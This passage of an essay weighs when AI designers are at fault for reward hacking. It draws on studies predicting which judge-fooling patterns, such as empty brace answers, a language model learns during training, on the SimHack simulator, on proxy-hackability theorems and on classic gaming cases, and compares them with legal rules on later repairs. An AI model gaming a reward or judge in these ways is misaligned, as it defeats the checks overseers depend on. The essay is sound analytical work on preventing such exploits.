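| Two patterns planted | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Lyu and colleagues chose the runs in the lower two rows so that exposure would disagree with one of the simpler measures, and this choice partly determined the result of the comparison. Exposure could still have been the measure that failed, but it failed in only one run. In that run, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 per cent of the time, barely more than its 26 per cent acceptance rate for the model's responses in general, so training did little to reinforce the pattern.

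One of the two-pattern runs closely resembles the invented example. The model produced one pattern 2.1 per cent of the time, and the judge accepted it on 61 per cent of problems. It produced the other 0.6 per cent of the time, and the judge accepted that one on 90 per cent. The researchers predicted that the more exposed pattern would take hold at around step 82, but it did so at step 60. All six of these exploits took hold within the range of steps recorded in advance, but earlier than the central estimate.

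### Why every exploit came on hard problems

The researchers trained separately on easy problems and on hard ones, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. No exploit took hold on the easy problems, even at an exposure of 9.4.

The training method compares each answer with the other seven to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, each accepted answer pushes the model with a strength of

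√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

An exploit that is the only accepted answer has a strength of about 2.5. If six honest answers are also accepted, its strength falls to about 0.35, a seventh as much. In the actual runs, an accepted exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets of problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

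Thaman likewise found more exploits on harder tasks, and the bicycle program rode in circles on a task where an untrained program rarely reached the goal. A designer with limited time to check for loopholes should spend it on tasks where programs rarely succeed in the intended way.

### What the predictions leave out

The experiment shows that someone who has a list of loopholes can work out which one a model will use first, but not that anyone could have written the list. The patterns were already known, and in the main runs the planted examples made up about a quarter of the preparatory training. In the three control runs without planted patterns, no exploit took hold.

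We can also use the natural rate to estimate roughly how long the model would have needed to learn an exploit. In the main runs, exploits took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded responses. At fewer than 0.03 of these a step, the model would need more than 8,000 steps to collect even 234, if the relationship held that far. Larger models that train for longer may reach that point, or may find empty answers that nobody has listed.

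Exposure did not predict later changes either. In three of the two-pattern runs, a second pattern had replaced the first exploit by the end, although its exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5. In each case, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. Once most answers are braces that the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time, a claim that it accepts 90 per cent of the time does better than average, provided the model still produces it occasionally. So if a designer repairs only the flaw with the highest exposure, the model may soon exploit another.

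### Predicting when an exploit takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicted when a known exploit would become dominant, meaning the first training step at which at least half of a model's responses were exploits. The models solved programming problems in which the researchers had left a loophole. In the main version, the instructions mentioned but didn't show a function that would test the program. A model could earn full marks by writing its own lenient test function.

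SimHack simulates the training process. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that the model's response will be correct, an exploit or something else. It draws imaginary responses from these probabilities, works out the rewards, and adjusts the probabilities for every problem, because an exploit that is rewarded on one problem becomes more likely on others. Deng and colleagues estimated the size of these adjustments from ten real runs with a very small model. They then forecast the results of eight new training plans for a model nearly seven times as large. The plans differed in the order of the problems, the number of responses to each, and the speed of learning.

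SimHack's forecasts of the typical takeover step were off by 11.3 per cent on average. They ranked the eight plans in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Using five real runs of each plan to forecast five others gave an error of 23.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.67. One plan lowers the average error of both methods, because each had an error of exactly zero on it. The exploit probably never became dominant in that plan, in which case the scoring rule puts the takeover at the last step. Without this plan, SimHack's average error is 12.9 per cent.

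Models that exploited the loophole more often before training did not always reach the halfway mark sooner. This is compatible with the Columbia results because Lyu and colleagues compared loopholes within a single run, while Deng and colleagues compared runs under different plans. In both studies, the loophole took over sooner when there were more responses per problem, as one would expect if exposure grows with the number of responses.

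Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four better orderings of the problems. In real training, these delayed the takeover by 96.6 per cent on average compared with four other orderings. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen orderings, because one of the others put the most exploitable problems first.

SimHack is of limited use for judging foresight because it learns from runs in which the exploit has already happened and somebody has labelled it, so it can't warn of an unknown loophole. It is still useful to a designer who knows about a loophole but can't easily close it, a situation Deng and colleagues expect to become more common as training environments grow more complex.

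### Nearly every stand-in reward can fail somewhere

These forecasts concern particular loopholes. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that almost any proxy, or stand-in for the true goal, is hackable in principle.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, it scores higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. If it earns a reward for both the attic and the bedroom, it never scores higher for a set of rooms that the owner likes less, so that proxy reward is safe.

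The proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else. It scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Another cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen. It is worth 1.4 to the owner but scores only 0.4, so the proxy favours the worse robot.

The theorem guarantees such a reversal for almost every proxy when there are finitely many situations and actions, every situation is reachable, and the reward depends only on the current situation and action. The designer must also allow at least one behaviour together with every slight change to its probabilities. The theorem still applies if the designer considers only behaviours that score nearly the maximum, or only those that are nearly free of randomness. If only finitely many behaviours are possible, a safe proxy exists that is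 neither constant nor equivalent to the true goal, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the impossibility result to simulators. Under similar conditions, a simulator that doesn't rank all behaviours as reality does will reverse reality's ranking of some pair, unless all behaviours score the same in one of them. There is a limit on how large the reversals can be. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than δ. Simulator and reality then cannot disagree about two behaviours by more than ε points each, in opposite directions, as long as

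1 / (1 − γ) < √(ε / δ),

where γ is the discount factor. The left side is roughly the number of future steps that matter. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, so an error of 0.001 allows reversals of up to about 10 points out of a possible 100.

This would not have helped Feldt much with his aircraft brakes, because δ is the simulator's error in the worst situation. His simulator was accurate for ordinary landings but completely wrong when a force overflowed. δ is therefore 1, and the guarantee against small reversals extends barely more than one step ahead.

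Neither theorem shows that a designer was at fault, because both apply to careful and careless designers alike. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that training is unlikely to reach. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, even if its owner would prefer that.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reproduces a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to what a critic needs. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true goal under some reference behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the behaviour that scores best on it serves the true goal worse than the reference behaviour does. For the racing boat, the reference could be ordinary human play. Exposure adds an estimate of whether training will reach a particular failure.

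### What to expect of a designer in 2026

Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from each model, about 5 per cent of the 76,800 that a training run produces. The sampling should take an even smaller share of the computing, because it doesn't update the model. Testing the judges took about 12 hours on one graphics card, while an average run in the main experiment took 4.8 hours on a more powerful one. A designer can reuse the results for a judge in every later run.

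These figures leave out part of the burden in the Hand formula, namely the work of collecting the patterns and writing rules to recognise them, although both are now public. If an exploit wastes one run and sampling always prevents it, using 5 per cent of a run's resources on sampling is justified when the chance of an exploit is above 5 per cent. On hard problems with planted patterns, 12 of 21 runs had an exploit. In the unplanted model the chance was probably far below 5 per cent, so the risk of a wasted run alone would not justify the sampling. If the trained model will mark real examinations, the possible loss is much larger, and the burden of sampling is small by comparison.

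Testing the judge first is sensible. One judge in the experiment, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4 per cent of problems, and no run that used it had an exploit. A designer who chooses such a judge does not need to predict which of these patterns the model would use.

General accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a judge. One judge marked 97.9 per cent of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3 per cent for the model it was developed from. Yet on hard problems, the more accurate judge was exploited in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. Before Huang and colleagues published their tests, a designer could reasonably have picked the more accurate judge. A designer who does so now without trying a few empty answers is ignoring a public warning.

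An even simpler precaution in this experiment would have been to accept only a whole number as the final answer. Every correct answer was a whole number, so this rule would have excluded all 14 patterns. But a rule could also have marked such answers, without any judge. Lyu and colleagues chose these problems so that they could tell which rewards were undeserved. No such rule exists for essays or proofs, so testing the judge matters more there.

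It is harder to justify expecting developers to use SimHack. The ten runs behind it took about 133 hours of processor time, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so it would save processor time for a developer comparing at least three plans. But those figures leave out the sampling that each forecast starts from. For the main loophole, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems. That is about a million responses, roughly as many as 20 ordinary runs of the larger model would produce. A large company comparing dozens of plans might find that worthwhile, but a small laboratory could reasonably decline to do it.

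Both papers appeared late in 2026, so a designer who trained a model that spring can't be blamed for not calculating exposure. But it was already reasonable to expect the designer to try the published patterns on the judge.

### Why the same standard does not fit 1994 or 2016

Karl Sims had time to sample random creatures. Nine minutes, or five per cent of his three-hour run, would have been enough to look at a good many. But to measure how often a pattern occurred, he would first have had to think of it, and nobody had given him a list of patterns that included tall bodies falling over.

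A sample taken before training is also less informative for an evolutionary search than for a language model. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mostly makes a language model produce more of what it already writes occasionally. If so, a large enough sample from the untrained model will contain most of what training could later amplify. An evolutionary program keeps altering and combining bodies for a hundred generations, and its winners can look unlike anything in the first generation. Some of Sims's first random creatures may well have toppled over, but Krčah's first creatures were much less likely to include a thin pole with a heavy head that kicked its foot into the air.

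The racing boat raises a similar difficulty. A program that starts by steering at random will almost never complete a lap of the lagoon, so the measured exposure of circling would have been close to zero. The program could still have learned to circle one target at a time, since each target earned points on its own. There was also no fallible judge to test, because the game awarded points for every target. OpenAI would have learned more by playing the game for ten minutes than by measuring exposure or looking for a faulty judge.

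## What an easy patch shows about fault

A critic who can't show that the designer should have predicted an exploit can still argue that the designer was careless to leave out such an easy fix. Several classic exploits ended when somebody added a line of code or changed one setting.

This is a good argument under the Hand formula. The burden of a precaution is usually an estimate, because the defendant never took it. A designer who has patched a loophole has taken the precaution, though only afterwards, so everyone can see that it was possible, that it worked and how long it took. Suppose the patch took ten minutes, and the team would lose 24 hours of work by building on a spoiled run. The patch is then worth making in advance if the chance of that exploit is above 0.7 per cent, and few designers could claim to have been 99.3 per cent sure that it wouldn't happen.

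### Closing a loophole and finding it

Those ten minutes don't include the time it takes to find the loophole. After an exploit, the designer can watch what the system does and go straight to the faulty line, but before training, the designer has to think of all the ways the reward function might go wrong and check whether each one is real.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the designer can think of 200 possible loopholes and needs two hours to check each. Checking them all would take 400 hours and could save only 24, so it isn't worth doing even if an exploit is certain. But watching the trained system for 15 minutes is worth it once the chance of an exploit passes about 1 per cent.

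| Precaution | Time it takes | Chance of an exploit above which it is worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Close one known loophole | 10 minutes | 0.7% |
| Watch the trained system | 15 minutes | 1.0% |
| Check one suspected loophole | 2 hours | 8.3% |
| Check all 200 loopholes | 400 hours | Never |

In the rows about a single loophole, the percentage is the chance that the system exploits that loophole. The figures assume that each precaution always works. If watching catches only four exploits in five, the threshold for watching rises to 1.3 per cent.

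A sensible designer would check the most likely loopholes and skip the rest. If only one exploit can spoil a run, at most 12 of the 200 loopholes can each have at least an 8.3 per cent chance of doing so, so at most 12 are worth two hours of checking. If all 200 are equally likely, each has a 0.5 per cent chance and justifies only about seven minutes. The designers of the bicycle reward had a much easier task, because their reward function was short and one obvious question about it would have exposed the loophole.

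The critic's argument also holds against a designer who was warned about the specific flaw. If a colleague has already pointed out that the counter will count the same parcel twice, the designer doesn't have to search for the flaw and only has to make the ten-minute fix.

An easy patch is usually evidence of fault only if loopholes that are easy to close also tend to be easy to find, and there is no strong reason to think they do. A wrong sign in a physics program takes seconds to correct but may take weeks to find. By contrast, ten minutes of play would have revealed the racing boat's loophole, but closing it meant replacing the game's score with a new reward function.

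### Why courts keep repairs from the jury

Courts have long been wary of treating a later fix as proof of earlier fault. In *Hart v Lancashire and Yorkshire Rly Co* (1869), the English judge Baron Bramwell said that "people do not furnish evidence against themselves simply by adopting a new plan" to prevent another accident. He thought the contrary view "barbarous". He also rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

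*Who Knew?* (Boyko and Vacca, 2007) traces how American courts adopted the idea. In 1883 the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's repairs to a switch as proof of negligence. It reasoned that someone who had taken all reasonable care might still add safeguards after an unexpected accident, and that the most careful people were the most likely to do so. The court thought that holding the repair against them would be unfair and encourage others to leave the danger in place. In 1892 the United States Supreme Court took the same view in the case of a sawmill owner who had changed the machinery after a pulley fell on a man. It added that such evidence would distract the jury and prejudice it against the defendant.

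Under *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a measure taken after an injury can't be used to prove negligence if it would have made the injury less likely. The rule has applied in American federal courts since 1975, and most states have a similar one. Since 1997 it has also covered claims that a product was defective or needed a warning.

The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for excluding evidence of a repair. The first was that a repair is just as consistent with an accident that was nobody's fault, or the victim's own, as with negligence. The committee admitted that this reason wouldn't be enough by itself, because a repair might still suggest some fault. It gave more weight to the second reason, that the law should not discourage people from making things safer.

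Some older decisions were less strict. In *Dale v Del Lack and WRR Co*, a New York case of 1878, the court accepted that repairing a road immediately after an accident may be some evidence that the road needed repair. It did not extend this to a railway bridge that the company rebuilt in a different material long after the accident, perhaps for reasons unconnected with passenger safety. The same distinction is useful for exploits. A patch suggests an earlier lapse if the designer switches a disabled check back on, because that repairs something that was out of order, but not if the designer adds a check that nobody had thought of, which is an improvement.

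Critics of a reward function aren't bound by the legal rule against using later repairs to prove negligence, but the reasons behind it still matter. Both careful and careless designers usually patch a loophole once it has spoiled their results. Suppose half of all designers are careless, and 95 per cent of the careful ones and 85 per cent of the careless ones patch. Learning that a designer patched then lowers the chance that the designer was careless from 50 to 47 per cent.

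The policy reason may be even stronger in research than in court. Most of what we know about the classic exploits comes from people who chose to report both the mistake and the fix. If every published patch were treated as an admission of fault, researchers would have a reason to stop publishing patches.

### What a repair can prove

Under the American rule, a court may still admit evidence of a later repair for other purposes. The drafting committee cited a 1961 case about an aircraft crash blamed on a faulty alternator shaft. The manufacturer's later redesign was admissible to show that a safer shaft had been feasible. In another case, the warning signs a road contractor put up after an accident helped show that it controlled that stretch of road.

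A patch can settle the same questions about an exploit. If a ten-minute change then solved the problem, a designer who claims that nothing could have been done is wrong. A patch can also show who could correct the fault, as when the physicists in the carbon project changed their own energy model.

A defendant can usually keep out evidence that a precaution was feasible by conceding that it was. A designer can likewise concede that one line would have prevented the exploit and still deny that anyone could have known beforehand which line was needed.

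But courts disagree about what "feasible" means. Eberwine (2005), in *Hindsight Bias and the Subsequent Remedial Measures Rule*, found that some take it to mean possible and others practical. In her main example, a man attacked a woman at the dark end of a railway platform in Philadelphia, and she sued the transit authority. The authority had installed a new fluorescent light four days after the attack. An employee testified that staff checked the lights every day. The appeal court held that the jury could hear about the new light because the authority had claimed to have taken all reasonable care.

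Eberwine argues that hindsight bias makes such evidence dangerous. The judge told the jurors not to treat the new light as proof of negligence, but once they knew about it, the old lighting probably looked less reasonable. Jurors are more likely to hear such evidence under the broader meaning of "feasible", because the other side can introduce it even if the defendant says only that a precaution was impractical. With exploits, the patch proves that the fix was possible. Whether it was practical to look for the loophole beforehand depends on how much work the search would have taken, which the patch doesn't show.

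Experiments confirm that repairs influence verdicts. *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* describes two that Chao ran with a student, Kylie Santos. More than 1,700 online participants watched a short video of a trial and gave a verdict. In one case, a tenant had fallen down a steep staircase, and some participants learned that the landlord had since rebuilt it with a landing. In the other, a man had injured himself on a snowboard, and some participants learned that the manufacturer had since redesigned it. In both cases, this information made the injured person more likely to win.

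In the snowboard case, the redesign may also have reduced what a winning snowboarder would have received. Damages fell from $310,000 to $259,000, and the rate of contributory negligence (the snowboarder's own fault) rose from 31 to 46 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the fall in the amount he would have received was. Chao suggests that the redesign made the manufacturer look less blameworthy. The staircase case showed no such effect, so the finding is tentative.

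Anecdotes about exploits usually end with the fix, so their readers are in the same position as the participants who heard about the repair. These readers may be more likely to find the designer at fault, though perhaps also more forgiving.

### "Unforgivable" software flaws

A method from computer security seems to support the critic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, wants software companies to eliminate easily prevented flaws. In 2025 it published *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities*, which calls a flaw unforgivable if an easy measure would have prevented it. The term comes from a 2007 paper by Steve Christey of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. He called such flaws "beacons of a systematic disregard for secure development practices". Most of the 13 types he listed still occur in some form.

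The NCSC started from a list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness and identified 11 general measures against them. It scored each measure from 1 (easiest) to 3 on cost, knowledge (how widely programmers know and understand it) and technical feasibility. A total of 3 or 4 counts as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard.

| Measure | Cost | Knowledge | Feasibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
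| Checking all input before using it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (easy) |
| Converting input to a safe form | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 (medium) |
| Running the program in a restricted area | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 (medium) |
| Choosing a safer programming language | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 (hard) |

Converting input to a safe form can take a single command that turns whatever the user typed into a number. This costs as little as checking the input and is just as feasible, but the NCSC still rates it as medium because few programmers use or understand it. Similarly, a one-line patch shows that a fix was inexpensive and feasible, but not whether a competent designer would have known to write it.

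The scores are based on the assumption that programmers build a measure in from the start, because adding it to a finished product can cost far more. For reward exploits, adding the measure later often costs less, because the exploit shows the designer exactly where to make the change.

The NCSC's worked example is an invented flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a company's database. Analysts compare the program before and after an update and find three changes, two of medium difficulty and one easy. The NCSC concludes that the flaw was unforgivable, although it was difficult to find.

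This makes sense when an easy measure protects against a whole class of flaws. Programmers who check all input don't have to search for the particular input an attacker will abuse. But the example doesn't show that the easy change would have stopped the attack without the other two. The owner of the *Anna C* had to pay only for damage that a bargee on board would have prevented, and the same limit should apply here. The NCSC also leaves open whether being unaware of a flaw is itself unforgivable.

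A student competition shows how important it is to identify the right measure. Lehman and colleagues report that programs in a 1997 course at the University of Texas at Austin played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by immediately choosing a square very far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed.

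The distant square was a legal move, so a program that rejected it would have broken the rules. An input check, the easy fix that makes the opponents' mistake look unforgivable, would therefore not have worked. The opponents needed to store a list of the occupied squares instead of the whole board. That technique is also simple, and graduate students in computer science could be expected to know it, but using it would have meant rewriting more than one line.

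The NCSC's method can be adapted to reward exploits if the knowledge score reflects the date of the experiment. The scores below are rough judgements.

| Patch | Cost | Knowledge at the time | Feasibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the range of Feldt's braking forces | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (easy) |
| Punishing the bicycle for riding away from the goal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 (easy) |
| Letting Sims's creatures settle before scoring them | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 (medium) |
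| Tracking copying rates along each line of descent in Ofria's experiment | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 (hard) |

The patch to Sims's creatures is as easy to make as the range check, but programmers had known about overflow for decades, while few people had used simulated evolution to design bodies that could fall over.

### Food, poison, food, poison

Sometimes an easy patch does point to fault. In an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, for example, simulated animals could pass a test of learning without looking at the objects, because food and poison always alternated. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a blind person who identifies poisonous mushrooms by their colour. Randomising the order of food and poison solved the problem.

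If a coin toss decides whether each object is food or poison, an animal that alternates is right only half the time. Shuffling a list with equal numbers of each works nearly as well if the list is long. In a shuffled list of 20, each object differs from the one before it about 53 per cent of the time. In a list of four, the figure is about 67 per cent, so an animal could still gain by alternating.

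Most of the 200 possible loopholes in the earlier example needed a separate check, but a designer can randomise the order without foreseeing any particular pattern. This takes one line of code and prevents an animal from exploiting alternation, pairs, or any other fixed order. If the line takes two minutes to write and a spoiled run wastes 24 hours, it is worth writing when the chance of such an exploit is above 0.14 per cent.

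The precaution was also familiar, because psychologists had faced the same problem in experiments where animals chose between two objects. In 1933 L. W. Gellermann published orders of trials in which an animal that alternated between the two would score no better than chance. Ellefsen and his colleagues were not psychologists, but their experiment was the same kind of learning test. They had already randomised which objects were edible in each generation, for a similar reason.

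In the designers' defence, they were guarding against knowledge that passes from one generation to the next, whereas the alternating order was a pattern within a single lifetime. Alternation also gives every animal equal amounts of food and poison, but a shuffled list does too, so there was no good reason to keep the order fixed.

They could also have caught the problem with a general test, even if nobody had suspected the order. An animal whose senses are disconnected should be right about half the time, so if it does much better, it is getting the answer from something other than the objects.

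The omission was therefore a small lapse, which the researchers found and corrected themselves. The ease of the patch is weaker evidence of their fault than the fact that the precaution was routine and they didn't have to search for it.

### What happened after the patch

A patch also gives a clue to how many other loopholes there were. The patched systems fall into three groups.

| What followed | Systems |
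|---|---|
| The patch held | The food-and-poison networks, Sims's creatures, Cheney's soft robots, the robots in the game NERO |
| A new exploit appeared | Krčah's jumping creatures, Ofria's copying organisms, the language models with one pattern blocked |
| The project ended | The search for new arrangements of carbon atoms |

NERO was a 2005 video game in which robots evolved while people played. Players could put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the commercial software on which the game ran. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots walked around the walls.

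Lehman and colleagues point out that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, which helps to explain why only some patches work. Training tends to find an easy way to score. Blocking that way solves the problem if the next easiest way is the intended behaviour, as it was for NERO's robots, but leads to another exploit if the next easiest way is another loophole.

One patch may achieve little. In Lyu and colleagues' blocked-pattern experiment, the model still learned to exploit the judge in all four runs. When they blocked the pattern that had originally won, the exploit came only 10 or 20 training steps later, in runs of 300.

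The evidence that patches kept working is weaker. Most of it comes from the researchers' own short accounts, which tend to stop once the experiment works. A later exploit that raised the score only slightly might have gone unnoticed. For GenProg, the collection reports that changes to the tests and restrictions on the programs "eventually" produced real repairs, which suggests that some of the early patches failed.

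### Two readings of repeated patches

Someone defending the designer can use a chain of patches to argue that no single oversight explains the failure. If Krčah had ruled out the motionless tower from the start, the upside-down pole could have spoiled his first experiment instead of a later one. In that case, leaving out the first patch did less damage than it seems, much as the bargee's absence made no difference to the collision. Prevention would also have taken more work than any one patch suggests, because the designer would have had to find every loophole.

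A critic can reply that the designer kept using a method that had already failed. The first exploit gave the designer evidence from their own system, which is usually more specific than anything in the literature. A designer who then chooses another narrow patch is making a new decision with better information.

Both arguments can be right at different points in the same project. Suppose half of all reward functions are sound and lead to an exploit in 10 per cent of runs, and the other half are leaky and lead to one in 80 per cent. Suppose also that a narrow patch doesn't change these rates, and that every exploit sets the project back 24 hours because the run has to start again. Finally, suppose a complete redesign takes 15 hours and prevents all exploits.

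| Exploits so far | Chance that the reward function is leaky | Chance of an exploit in the next run | Expected loss in the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% | 10.8 hours |
| One | 89% | 72% | 17.3 hours |
| Two | 98% | 79% | 18.9 hours |

Before the first run, the redesign takes 15 hours and would save only 10.8 in that run, so a designer who plans only one run can reasonably skip it. After one exploit, the redesign is worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of 17.3 hours. A designer who applies a narrow patch then and suffers a second exploit is at fault for the second but not the first. If the redesign took 20 hours, even two exploits wouldn't justify it for a single further run, although they might if the team planned several.

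In real cases, nobody knows these probabilities, but a critic can ask whether successive exploits used the same weakness. In Krčah's case they did, because both the tower and the pole gained from being tall. This counts somewhat against his second measure, although he had at least changed what he was measuring. Ofria's organisms twice got past a test that he ran only once on each mutant. After the second failure he stopped relying on that test and tracked whole lines of descent, which is how a designer should respond when a method keeps failing.

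GenProg's exploits are harder to treat as a connected series because they happened in separate projects with different tests. The designer of a later project wasn't to blame for an earlier project's weak tests, but may have known about them.

The carbon project ended after a second impossible result, which fits either reading. If the physicists' model had dozens of weak spots, correcting them one at a time could have taken months, and giving up was reasonable. But the team could have limited the search to arrangements with realistic distances between atoms, where the physicists had more reason to trust their model. It is unclear whether anyone suggested this before the collaboration ended.
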